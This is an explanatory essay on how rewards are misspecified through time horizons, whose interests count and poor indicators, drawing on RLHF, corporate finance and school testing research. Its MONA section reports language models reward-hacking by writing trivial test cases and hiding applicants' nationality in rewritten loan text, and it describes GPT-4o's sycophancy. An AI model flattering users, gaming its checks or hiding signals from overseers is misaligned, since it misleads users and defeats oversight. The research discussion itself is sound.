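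Thumbs-up ratings have a very short time horizon. Someone who asks whether to leave a job can rate the answer within seconds but may not find out for months whether the advice was good. OpenAI gave this explanation in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The time horizon probably doesn't explain everything, because some people might still prefer flattery a year later. The update also combined several changes, including some to the model's memory of past conversations, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up signal.

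OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem, partly because none of them measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test to compare the reactions of a small number of users who got the new model with those of other users, and those who got it seemed to like it. But the test relied on data such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so it had much the same weakness as the training. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the numbers were positive, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

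OpenAI first changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, then restored the earlier version, which took about a day. It also changed how it approves updates, promising to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results are good. It said volunteers would try some models before general release, and that it would give long-term user satisfaction heavy weight when using feedback.

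Long-term satisfaction still needs a measure, and an obvious candidate is whether people keep using the product. A forum post, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*, points out that a company that releases only the updates that improve retention is in effect running another round of reinforcement learning, even if retention never appears in the training reward. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish that this happened with GPT-4o. People may come back to a flattering chatbot for years, in which case a longer horizon would make the problem worse.

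### Earnings targets and vesting dates

A listed company that spends money on research usually reports lower earnings that quarter, while any income from the research comes later. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked American executives, most of them chief financial officers, how they deal with this, and received usable answers from about 400 companies.

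Eighty percent of respondents said that a company likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter might cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance. About 55 percent said it might delay a new project, even if this slightly reduced the company's value. Only 8 percent said it might alter its accounting assumptions. Seventy-eight percent would give up some economic value for smoother earnings.

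One question came close to an experiment. It described a project with a return of 16 percent at a company whose capital cost 12 percent, so the project was worth doing. Going ahead would reduce this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share, and analysts expected $1.90. The executives gave these average probabilities that their company would go ahead:

| Earnings per share without the project | With the project | Average probability of going ahead |
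|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project and its immediate cost are the same in every row. The probability drops most when the 10 cents determine whether the company meets the forecast. But it doesn't rise again when the company would miss the forecast anyway, so executives also seem to worry about the size of a miss.

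Most of the executives thought they were making the right choice. They expected investors to punish even a small miss severely, reasoning that a sound company can always find a few cents somewhere. One compared a miss to seeing a single cockroach and assuming hundreds more are behind the walls. Graham and colleagues accept that sacrificing some value may be the best available decision while investors react like this. Executives also gave more weight to the share price and their own reputations than to bonuses, so rewriting a bonus scheme might not change much.

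These are answers to hypothetical questions, and only about one in ten of the executives contacted replied. Respondents may also have repeated what they learned at business school. But they had little reason to exaggerate their willingness to destroy value, and Graham and colleagues suspect that the true figures are higher.

*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) studies the behaviour of real companies. Chief executives receive part of their pay in shares and options that they may not sell until a set date, when the equity vests. In the paper's model, an executive cares about the share price in each quarter in proportion to the number of shares they will sell that quarter. A vesting schedule thus assigns weights to future dates, much as γ does, except that the weights jump when a large block vests.

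Vesting dates are useful to researchers because boards mostly fix them several years in advance. If a chief executive chooses to sell shares and cuts investment in the same quarter, bad news about the company may have caused both. But news that arrives this quarter cannot have affected a vesting schedule set three years ago.

In quarters when the amount of vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold about $140,000 more in shares. Growth in research and capital spending was lower by an annualised 0.2 percent of total assets, or 11 percent of the average ratio of investment to assets. Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance in those quarters, and chief executives' sales were concentrated just after the guidance.

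The cuts may not have been harmful. If chief executives tend to invest too much, worrying about the share price could restrain them. Boards might also have timed vesting for periods when they expected few good opportunities. Edmans and colleagues found similar results when they used only equity granted at least two years earlier, which makes deliberate timing less likely. They also found no sign of the other efficiency gains that a general effort to cut waste might produce. Both checks are indirect, since nobody can observe whether a particular investment would have paid off. A later paper, *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (Edmans, 2019), stresses that incentives can be shown to cause an action without showing that the action erodes long-term value. There is therefore good evidence that horizons affect investment, but weaker evidence that shareholders lose by it.

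### Making the horizon short on purpose

Lengthening the horizon carries a risk, because a program that takes later rewards into account can use its early steps to prepare a way of cheating. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) therefore propose MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), which trains programs with the shortest possible horizon.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. With MONA, each action gets credit only for its own immediate reward plus an approval score:

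r_MONA = r_immediate + r_approval

The approval score is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can think as far ahead as they like but must not wait to see what happens. In the council's case, a head teacher would judge each week's lessons by whether they seemed likely to help pupils in the long run, and the tutors would get nothing extra if the June results turned out well.

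Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a language model that first wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. Another language model scored whether the test cases were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The code's score depended on how many of those test cases it passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy test cases, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward was high, but the code did badly on a proper set of tests the researchers had kept back.

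Under MONA, the model was scored in the same way, except that the first step got no credit for success in the second. Its measured reward was lower, but its code was better. Since the scoring was otherwise the same, the difference must have come from the horizon. However, the setting was artificial because it had only two steps and the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

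In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected them using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the nationality without mentioning it, by describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. With MONA, it didn't learn to do this. But the hidden signals returned when the researchers based approval on the outcome of having a second copy of the model, which was no longer learning, read the text and make the decision. The method works only if approval depends on the overseer's judgement instead of the outcome.

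This requirement limits what a program can learn. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved the move in advance, so a program trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. A very short horizon also works badly when the overseer is poor. In a simple grid game, a longer horizon made the program more likely to block a camera so that it could score twice, but when the approval scores were noisy, the program needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for systems much more capable than those of early 2025, for which they preferred better monitoring instead.

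MONA would not have prevented GPT-4o's flattery either, because a flattering answer earns its reward in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues mention an opposite proposal by Liang and colleagues (2025), in which people see an answer's simulated consequences before they rate it. This gives raters a longer horizon and makes flattery less attractive, but it also brings outcomes back into the reward. A longer horizon helps when time would expose a bad result, but it hurts when the optimiser could use that time to corrupt the measurement.

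### Combining goals with different horizons

People often have goals with different time horizons. The council may want passes this June and pupils who still use mathematics in ten years. Pitis shows that giving each goal its own discount factor and adding the two totals can produce a plan that nobody ever carries out.

His example is a person who chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, because the person cares much less about playing in the future than about playing today. Work is worth 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

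| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice with the same numbers, so the best plan is again to play for one day. They end up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

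No single discount factor suits both work and play. Viewed a day earlier, a difference between two plans keeps half its value if it concerns play and nine tenths if it concerns work. A single Markov reward, which ignores the past, would have to discount both by the same factor. Pitis proves more generally that when goals may have different discount factors, no combined Markov reward can meet a set of reasonable conditions. These include that the combination is indifferent between two options whenever every separate goal is, and that tomorrow's choices agree with today's plan.

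Letting the reward depend on the past in a limited way fixes this problem. The program stores one extra number for each goal, its weight, and multiplies it by that goal's discount factor at every step. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, while playing for one more day first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the person goes to work as planned.

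This makes behaviour consistent by giving today's preferences authority over all later days, which Pitis considers too much authority when the preferences belong to different people or generations. He suggests a compromise called historical discounting, in which past preferences gradually lose influence to current ones. A council that used it could commit its tutors to a plan lasting several years, and councillors elected later would gradually gain the power to change the plan. How fast the old council's influence should fade is a question of fairness that can't be settled mathematically.

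## Scope of welfare: whose interests and which effects are counted

The council's contract also left open whose results count. The scope of welfare covers which people a reward counts, which effects on them it counts, and how it combines those effects into one number. Whoever writes a reward sets this scope, even if they never think about it.

### Four pupils and ten hours

Suppose four pupils would score 20, 46, 60 and 90 on a test with a pass mark of 50. A tutor has ten hours to share among them, and each hour adds one mark to the score of the pupil who gets it. The best use of the time depends on how the tutor's reward combines the four scores.

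| What the tutor is paid for | Before | Best use of the ten hours | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of passes | 2 | Four hours for the pupil on 46; the other six make no difference | 3 |
| Lowest mark | 20 | All ten hours for the pupil on 20 | 30 |
| Average mark | 54 | Any division | 56.5 |

A tutor paid for each pupil who passes has no reason to teach the weakest pupil, because even ten hours of teaching would leave that pupil 20 marks short of passing. The tutor could also go home after four hours without losing any pay.

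How the tutor divides the ten hours doesn't affect the average, but only because an hour of teaching raises any pupil's mark by one. If the weakest pupil needed two hours to gain each mark, a tutor paid according to the average would teach only the other pupils. A tutor paid according to the lowest mark would still give her all ten hours, and she would gain five marks.

Economists call such rules social welfare functions. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) describes two common ones. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's utility with equal weight, while a Rawlsian function counts only the worst-off person's utility. Paying for total marks is utilitarian only if a mark is worth the same to every pupil. If an extra mark does more good for a pupil on 20 than for one on 90, a utilitarian would also favour the weakest pupil.

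Maximising the sum and maximising the average lead to the same teaching as long as the class stays the same. But if the weakest pupil misses the test, the average rises from 54 to about 65, although the sum falls from 216 to 196. The lowest mark rises from 20 to 46, far more than ten hours of teaching could achieve. A rule meant to protect the weakest pupil therefore gives the school a strong reason to exclude her, unless someone fixes the list of pupils in advance. An average can also hide harm to people who are still on the list. In one traffic simulation, a program rewarded for average speed kept some cars from merging so that the rest could drive faster.

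### Proficiency targets in Chicago

American schools have worked under a reward much like the pass count. The No Child Left Behind Act, a federal law that took effect in 2002, judged schools largely by how many pupils reached a "proficient" score. Chicago's school district had introduced a similar system in 1996.

In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) used both reforms to study which pupils benefited. They grouped pupils by previous scores and compared those who took a test after it began to carry consequences with earlier pupils who took the same test when little depended on it. After each reform, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest.

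The weakest pupils might have been harder to teach, so that extra attention didn't show up in their scores. Another explanation is that teachers favoured pupils near the proficiency standard to produce more passes. The standard was stricter in some grades and years than in others, which helps to separate the two explanations, because moving the standard changes which pupils are near it but not how hard they are to teach. Neal and Schanzenbach concluded that teachers did shift their attention towards pupils near the standard. They inferred this from test scores, since they had no record of how teachers divided their time.

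Counting passes can make sense if pupils need a minimum level of reading to follow the next year's lessons, because getting one more pupil over that level may be worth more than adding a few marks elsewhere. It fits less well with the goal that gave the No Child Left Behind Act its name, because it leaves out progress by pupils who remain below the pass mark.

### How training on preferences combines people

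Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a reward learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. These people often disagree, but the reward model gives each answer a single score, so the fitting procedure has to combine their views.

The usual procedure uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a person chooses answer A over answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Two answers with equal reward each win half the time, and a larger gap in reward makes the choice more predictable. Because the model uses one r for everybody, it treats disagreement as random error around a shared opinion.

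Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences people's choices but isn't available to the reward model. In their invented example, the hidden context is income. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which slightly improves the answers for most users but badly harms the few who need the grant to afford college.

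Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned reward ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The proof is short. When the reward fits the data as well as possible,

Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where z ranges over the alternatives. The right-hand side increases with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

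Rewarding answers by Borda count differs from majority rule. Suppose 60 percent of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 60 percent of its comparisons with B and 60 percent with C, so its Borda count, the average of the two, is 0.6. Answer B wins 40 percent of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, so its count is 0.7. B therefore gets the higher reward, although most people prefer A. If the developers had left out C, A would have come first, even with everyone's opinions of A and B unchanged.

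The majority could also get its way by lying. If its members claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.4 and A would win. Raters who know how a company uses their answers may therefore have a reason to misreport them.

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that the Borda rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Critics say this rewards blandness. The theorem describes an ideal case with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

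How developers label the data can change the voting rule. Many take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward, and treat the minority's votes as noise. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. In the example, A wins both of its votes and comes first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF follows the majority on each pair if a single evaluator labels each comparison. An engineer could make any of these choices just to clean the data, without considering how they affect the voting rule.

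Hidden context can also concern which effects count. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public set of comparisons in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52 percent of the prompts. The model trained only on the harmlessness data did so for 4 percent, but it was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. The model trained on both sets did so for 25 percent of the prompts. Its training data did not indicate which standard each rater had applied.

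### A mild majority and a strong minority

Comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not by how much. Suppose 60 percent of users mildly prefer A and 40 percent strongly prefer B. On a scale from 0 to 1, the majority value A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, while the minority value A at 0 and B at 1. The average value is 0.36 for A and 0.64 for B, even though most users prefer A.

If everyone always chooses the answer they prefer, A wins 60 percent of the comparisons and gets the higher reward. The data would look the same if the majority cared intensely and the minority hardly at all. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that under such conditions no method can always rank answers correctly by their average value, however many comparisons it has.

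However, people who are nearly indifferent between two options don't always choose consistently, so the consistency of their choices gives some information about the strength of their preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each person chooses A over B with probability σ(β(u(A) − u(B))), where u is that person's valuation and β measures how reliably their choices follow it. The valuations above give the following results.

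| β | Majority choosing A | Minority choosing A | All choices for A | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 27% | 44% | B |
| 5 | 73% | 1% | 44% | B |
| 10 | 88% | 0% | 53% | A |
| No errors | 100% | 0% | 60% | A |

The learned reward switches from B to A at a β of about 8. More careful raters can therefore make the result worse by this standard, because their mild preferences look the same as strong ones.

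Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss with a ratio they call distortion. They divide the highest average value that any policy could achieve by the average value that a training method delivers, and take the worst case over all populations. Giving everyone A in the example produces a ratio of 0.64/0.36, or about 1.8. They proved that if each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

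(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

This is about 1.08 when β is 1 and about 5 when β is 10.

The proof uses a population whose choices could not identify the best answer, however much data were collected. For example, when β = 10, just under 5 percent of people might value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.01. The minority nearly always choose the special answer, and the majority choose against it only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of answers splits 50–50, even though the special answer is worth five times as much on average as any other.

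When β is large, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad as this limit, even if the model is free to give any answer. In practice, developers keep the trained model close to the original one, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The reward may fit the most frequently compared answers well but misrank those the model can give. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons.

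These are worst cases, and the populations behind them are contrived. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that RLHF ranks answers by average value when people's opinions vary independently and in the same way around each answer's average, under a mild condition on their spread. Opinions may vary roughly this way on many everyday questions, but not on the Pell Grant, which matters enormously to some users and hardly at all to others.

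A developer shouldn't necessarily want the average either, because a few people with extreme preferences can outweigh many others. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous. Averaging also requires a common scale for comparing the strength of different people's preferences.

Some disagreements need no compromise, because a chatbot can give different people different answers. For example, a college chatbot that knew students' family incomes could mention the Pell Grant to those who needed it. If half the users value only A and the other half only B, any fixed mixture of the two has an average value of 0.5, while giving each group its favourite yields 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, designed a training method that protects each of several overlapping groups, provided that developers list the groups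 in advance and the system can tell who belongs to them. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. In the group that fared worst, the best single mixture of coffees was worth 1.28 times what Nash learning delivered and 1.08 times what their method did.

### Direct and social alignment

A system that gives every user their favourite answer still leaves out people who never use it. Korinek and Balwit call a system directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, the person or organisation running it. They call it socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

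They describe a developer who builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network and finds that it has increased political polarisation. If he is dismayed, direct alignment has failed, because he left something he cared about out of the goal. If he sees the polarisation and carries on, the system is doing what he wants and the failure is one of social alignment. The software may be identical in both cases, but only the first developer has misspecified his reward. Writing the reward more carefully would help him, but the second developer would have no reason to do so.

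In economics, an externality is an uncompensated effect on someone who hasn't agreed to it. Social alignment requires an operator to take externalities into account, though not necessarily to eliminate them. A system that displaces some workers may still be worth using if its benefits are large enough. Adding a penalty for side effects to a program's reward could make the program more careful, but somebody would still have to decide which effects to penalise and how heavily.

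It is also unclear what society wants. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting procedure meeting a few modest conditions can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent social ranking, unless one person dictates the result. Korinek and Balwit respond with a weaker standard, calling a system socially aligned if it never contradicts the part of the ranking that everyone agrees on. If everyone prefers A to both B and C but people disagree about B and C, the system must rank A first but may rank B and C in either order. This standard seems workable for clear cases, such as saving lives. But larger groups usually agree on less, so it tends to constrain a system less as the system affects more people.

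### Shareholder welfare and market value

In a 1970 New York Times Magazine article, the economist Milton Friedman argued that a corporate executive is an employee of the company's owners and should therefore run the business as the owners wish. He said this would generally mean making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom.

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept that for many public companies the shareholders are the right people to count, but they argue that effects other than market value should count too. Shareholders are ordinary people, and some of them pay extra for electric cars or free-range chicken, so it would be strange if they wanted the companies they own to ignore everything but money.

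In one of their examples, a company can make $150 while causing $60 worth of pollution, or make $100 cleanly. The polluting option is better for market value, but its benefit to society is only $90. Suppose a shareholder gives harm to others a weight λ between 0, for someone who ignores it, and 1, for someone who counts it as heavily as profit. That shareholder votes for the clean option if

100 > 150 − 60λ,

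which means that λ must be above 5/6.

Friedman's supporters reply that companies should make money and leave individuals and governments to deal with the harm. This reply holds only if someone else can deal with the harm at least as well as the company can. In this example, the clean option costs the company $50 in profit, so someone else would have to be able to deal with the same harm for $50 or less.

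Shareholders might clean up the pollution themselves. If they could do so for $40, they would do better to let the company pollute and earn $150, then spend $40 of that on the cleanup. If the cleanup cost $70, it would be better not to pollute. Friedman's main example was charity, where his argument works well because a shareholder can give away a dollar as easily as a company can. Hart and Zingales contrast this with Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. Shareholders who object could spend their dividends on campaigning for gun control, but this might achieve less than if Walmart didn't sell the magazines. Even when repairing the damage is cheap, each small shareholder may leave it to the others.

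The law might make the company pay, for example through a pollution tax. A $60 tax would reduce the polluting option's profit to $90, and a company that cared only about profit would choose the clean option. Any charge above $50 would be enough. Hart and Zingales doubt that governments can be relied on for this. Some goals, such as treating workers with dignity, are hard to write into a regulation, and the US Supreme Court has put some matters largely beyond the reach of legislation.

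Customers and employees might also impose the cost, if polluting drove away enough of them to lose the company more than $50. When the drug company Turing raised the price of Daraprim fifty-fold, its chief executive, Martin Shkreli, said he had a duty to make as much money as possible for shareholders. Hart and Zingales point out that he could have refused to raise the price because the damage to the company's reputation would be disastrous, as it turned out to be. This kind of pressure works only when people notice the harm and can buy or work elsewhere.

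When none of these mechanisms costs the company as much as it gains from the harm, a reward based on market value leaves out something its shareholders may care about. Friedman's reply is then weak as a claim about what shareholders want. It still has some force as a warning about managers, who could justify almost any decision by appealing to ethics because ethics is harder to quantify than profit.

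Hart and Zingales propose that shareholders vote on such policies. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* adds that managers then no longer choose social goals alone, and that shareholders who care only about money can vote the proposals down. Hart and Zingales later argue in *The New Corporate Governance* (2022) that shareholder welfare also better explains why some investors now press companies to take actions that may reduce their market value.

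Without votes, takeovers can push companies the other way. A buyer who acquires the clean company for $120 and starts polluting makes $30, while one who pays $150 for the polluting company and cleans it up loses $50. Even shareholders who dislike pollution may sell to the first buyer, because each owns too few shares to affect the outcome. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". They think it has become less serious in the United States, where buyers now usually need to win a vote.

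A shareholder vote makes a company consider more effects, but only shareholders vote, so neighbours who breathe the pollution and own no shares count only as much as shareholders care about them. If most shareholders gave harm to others 80 percent of the weight they gave to profit, they would value the polluting option at $102 and vote for it, although it would leave society $10 worse off.

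## Measurement: what is observed in place of the goal

The council pays for passes because it can't see how much mathematics a pupil knows. A test records only the answers a pupil wrote down on one day, and the council has to infer the pupil's knowledge from them. Even a reward that counts results at the right time and for the right people can fail if what it measures is a poor guide to what its author cares about.

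### Constructs, indicators and validity

A construct is something people want to measure but can't observe directly, such as learning or health. An indicator is what they record instead. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls the statistical link between the two a measurement model. Anyone who uses an indicator relies on such a model, usually without writing it down. The council's model is that pupils who know more mathematics get more marks.

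Construct validity is the extent to which an indicator measures the construct it is meant to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for psychological testing. It differs from reliability, which is the consistency of a measurement. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) compares poor reliability to statistical variance and poor validity to statistical bias. A mathematics test written in difficult English may be reliable because it gives a pupil nearly the same mark every time. But if the pupil is still learning English, the mark partly reflects reading ability.

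A valid indicator should also have discriminant validity, meaning that it doesn't track things it isn't meant to measure. If marks on the mathematics test predicted later reading marks as well as they predicted later mathematics marks, the council could hardly claim that the test measured mathematics in particular. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) turns this idea into a statistical test for algorithms.

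An indicator may be poor before anyone rewards it, like the test written in difficult English. Another may be good until people have a reason to raise it, as when tutors start rehearsing old questions. Someone may also falsify the record, for example by altering answer sheets. These problems need different fixes. Plainer wording improves the test in difficult English, and locking up the answer sheets stops tutors from altering them, but neither prevents rehearsal.

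### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software used a year of insurance claims to give each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

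The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the software to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. It predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The software did not use race as an input.

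The bias came from the difference between being ill and getting treatment. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and an accurate prediction of cost has to reproduce this gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons for it, including poverty, difficulty reaching a clinic, lower trust in doctors and discrimination by doctors.

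Suppose each chronic illness adds $2,000 to a White patient's annual costs but only $1,600 to a Black patient's. A White patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five would then both cost $8,000 and get the same score, although the Black patient is sicker. These costs are invented, but the real pattern was similar. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

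Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on admissions in two ways. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They also trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the label, the outcome an algorithm learns to predict.

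| Label | Black share of the top 3 percent of scores | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the algorithm to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The new algorithm was better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones. The increase was smaller than in the simulation, which used patients' actual health instead of a prediction of it.

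The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost. By their measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores under the old label. The new label cut that difference by 84 percent, to 7,758.

Doctors corrected little of the bias themselves. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had picked at random from patients with similar scores.

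Cost was an understandable choice of label because the programme existed partly to save money, the whole industry used cost, and sick people generally cost more. It indicated need reasonably well for patients as a whole but was biased when used to compare two groups of them, and the usual accuracy checks did not reveal this. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It depends on diagnoses, so people who seldom see a doctor probably look healthier than they are. Neither label measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme, which is what a hospital with limited places most needs to know.

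*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the least biased of the three labels using the records of only 1,024 patients. The method still relied on someone having recorded a better outcome measure than cost.

### High-stakes and low-stakes tests

Campbell's warning about indicators applies to pupils and teachers because they try to get high test scores, whereas none of the patients was trying to get a high risk score. In *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, Ho and Polikoff (2025) warn that evidence of a test's validity collected when little depends on the results is not enough to justify using the test to hold schools accountable.

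Researchers check for inflated scores on a high-stakes test by comparing them with scores on a low-stakes test of similar skills. If pupils have learned more, scores on both tests should rise. For American states, the low-stakes test is often the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to samples of pupils.

In the 1990s, Kentucky and Texas made much larger gains on their own tests than on NAEP, according to the economist Brian Jacob's *High Stakes in Chicago* in Education Next. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) report that Kentucky's teachers attributed the early gains in their schools much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. The teachers couldn't be sure why scores rose, but they had little reason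 to play down their own teaching.

Jacob studied Chicago's 1996 school reforms. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades had to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up a grade, and schools with very low reading scores went on probation. By 2000, scores were about 0.3 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.2 higher in reading than expected from earlier trends and pupils' backgrounds. Similar cities elsewhere in the Midwest had no such rise.

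Chicago's pupils also took a state test, which had no direct consequences for them or their schools. They had been catching up with other Illinois cities before the reforms, and the trend in the third and sixth grades did not noticeably change afterwards. Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, incentives and behavior*, concludes that the policy did not raise younger pupils' scores on the state test, and that the gains on the Iowa test came from test-specific skills and greater effort.

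The comparison has weaknesses, which Jacob discusses in his Education Next article. The state test put more weight on solving problems and less on computation than the other test did. Pupils may also have tried harder on the test that counted, which would have made the two sets of scores diverge even if all the learning was general.

Individual questions on the Iowa test provide another check. The share of correct answers rose by 7.1 percentage points for number concepts and 6.8 for computation, but by only 4.3 for problem-solving. Number concepts and computation both carried a lot of weight on the test and are probably easier to drill. In reading, scores rose by about 5 points on every type of question. Pupils also left fewer questions blank, but Jacob found that guessing could explain only a small part of the gains.

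Teachers also responded by placing more pupils in special education, holding some back in earlier grades than the policy required, and spending less time on science and social studies. Economists analyse this shift in teaching time as a problem of dividing effort between tasks.

Narrow gains may still be worth having. The testing expert Daniel Koretz argues that a gain on the questions in a test is of no interest unless it reflects greater mastery of the whole subject. Jacob replies that a child who has learned to add fractions has learned something useful. That is a good defence of the teaching, but it doesn't justify reporting the higher score as an equal improvement in mathematics as a whole, which is how the public usually reads it.

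### Detecting teachers who cheat

Some teachers in Chicago raised scores by changing pupils' answers or giving pupils the correct ones. After the exam, school staff "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones, which gave them an opportunity to change answers. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for such cheating in third to seventh graders' answers to each question between 1993 and 2000.

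One was a large gain that disappeared the next year, because cheating raises scores without teaching anybody anything. Jacob and Levitt ranked classes by their gain in one year, g₁, and by the same pupils' gain in the next, g₂, with both ranks running from 0 to 1. They then calculated

g₁² + (1 − g₂)².

A class that falls from the 95th percentile one year to the 10th the next scores about 1.71, while a class with a gifted teacher that falls from the 95th to the 60th scores about 1.06.

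Jacob and Levitt also looked for suspicious patterns of answers: improbable blocks of identical answers, answers that were unusually alike across a class, classes that agreed far more on some questions than on others, and pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

Suspicious answers and large temporary gains can each appear in an honest class. The two were only weakly related in most of the data, but large temporary gains became much more common among the classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt used classes between the 50th and 75th percentiles of suspicious answers to predict how many classes at the top would show both signs by chance, and attributed the excess to cheating. For example, if they expected 70 out of 1,000 classes to show both and found 150, they would estimate that 80 had cheated, but they could not identify which ones.

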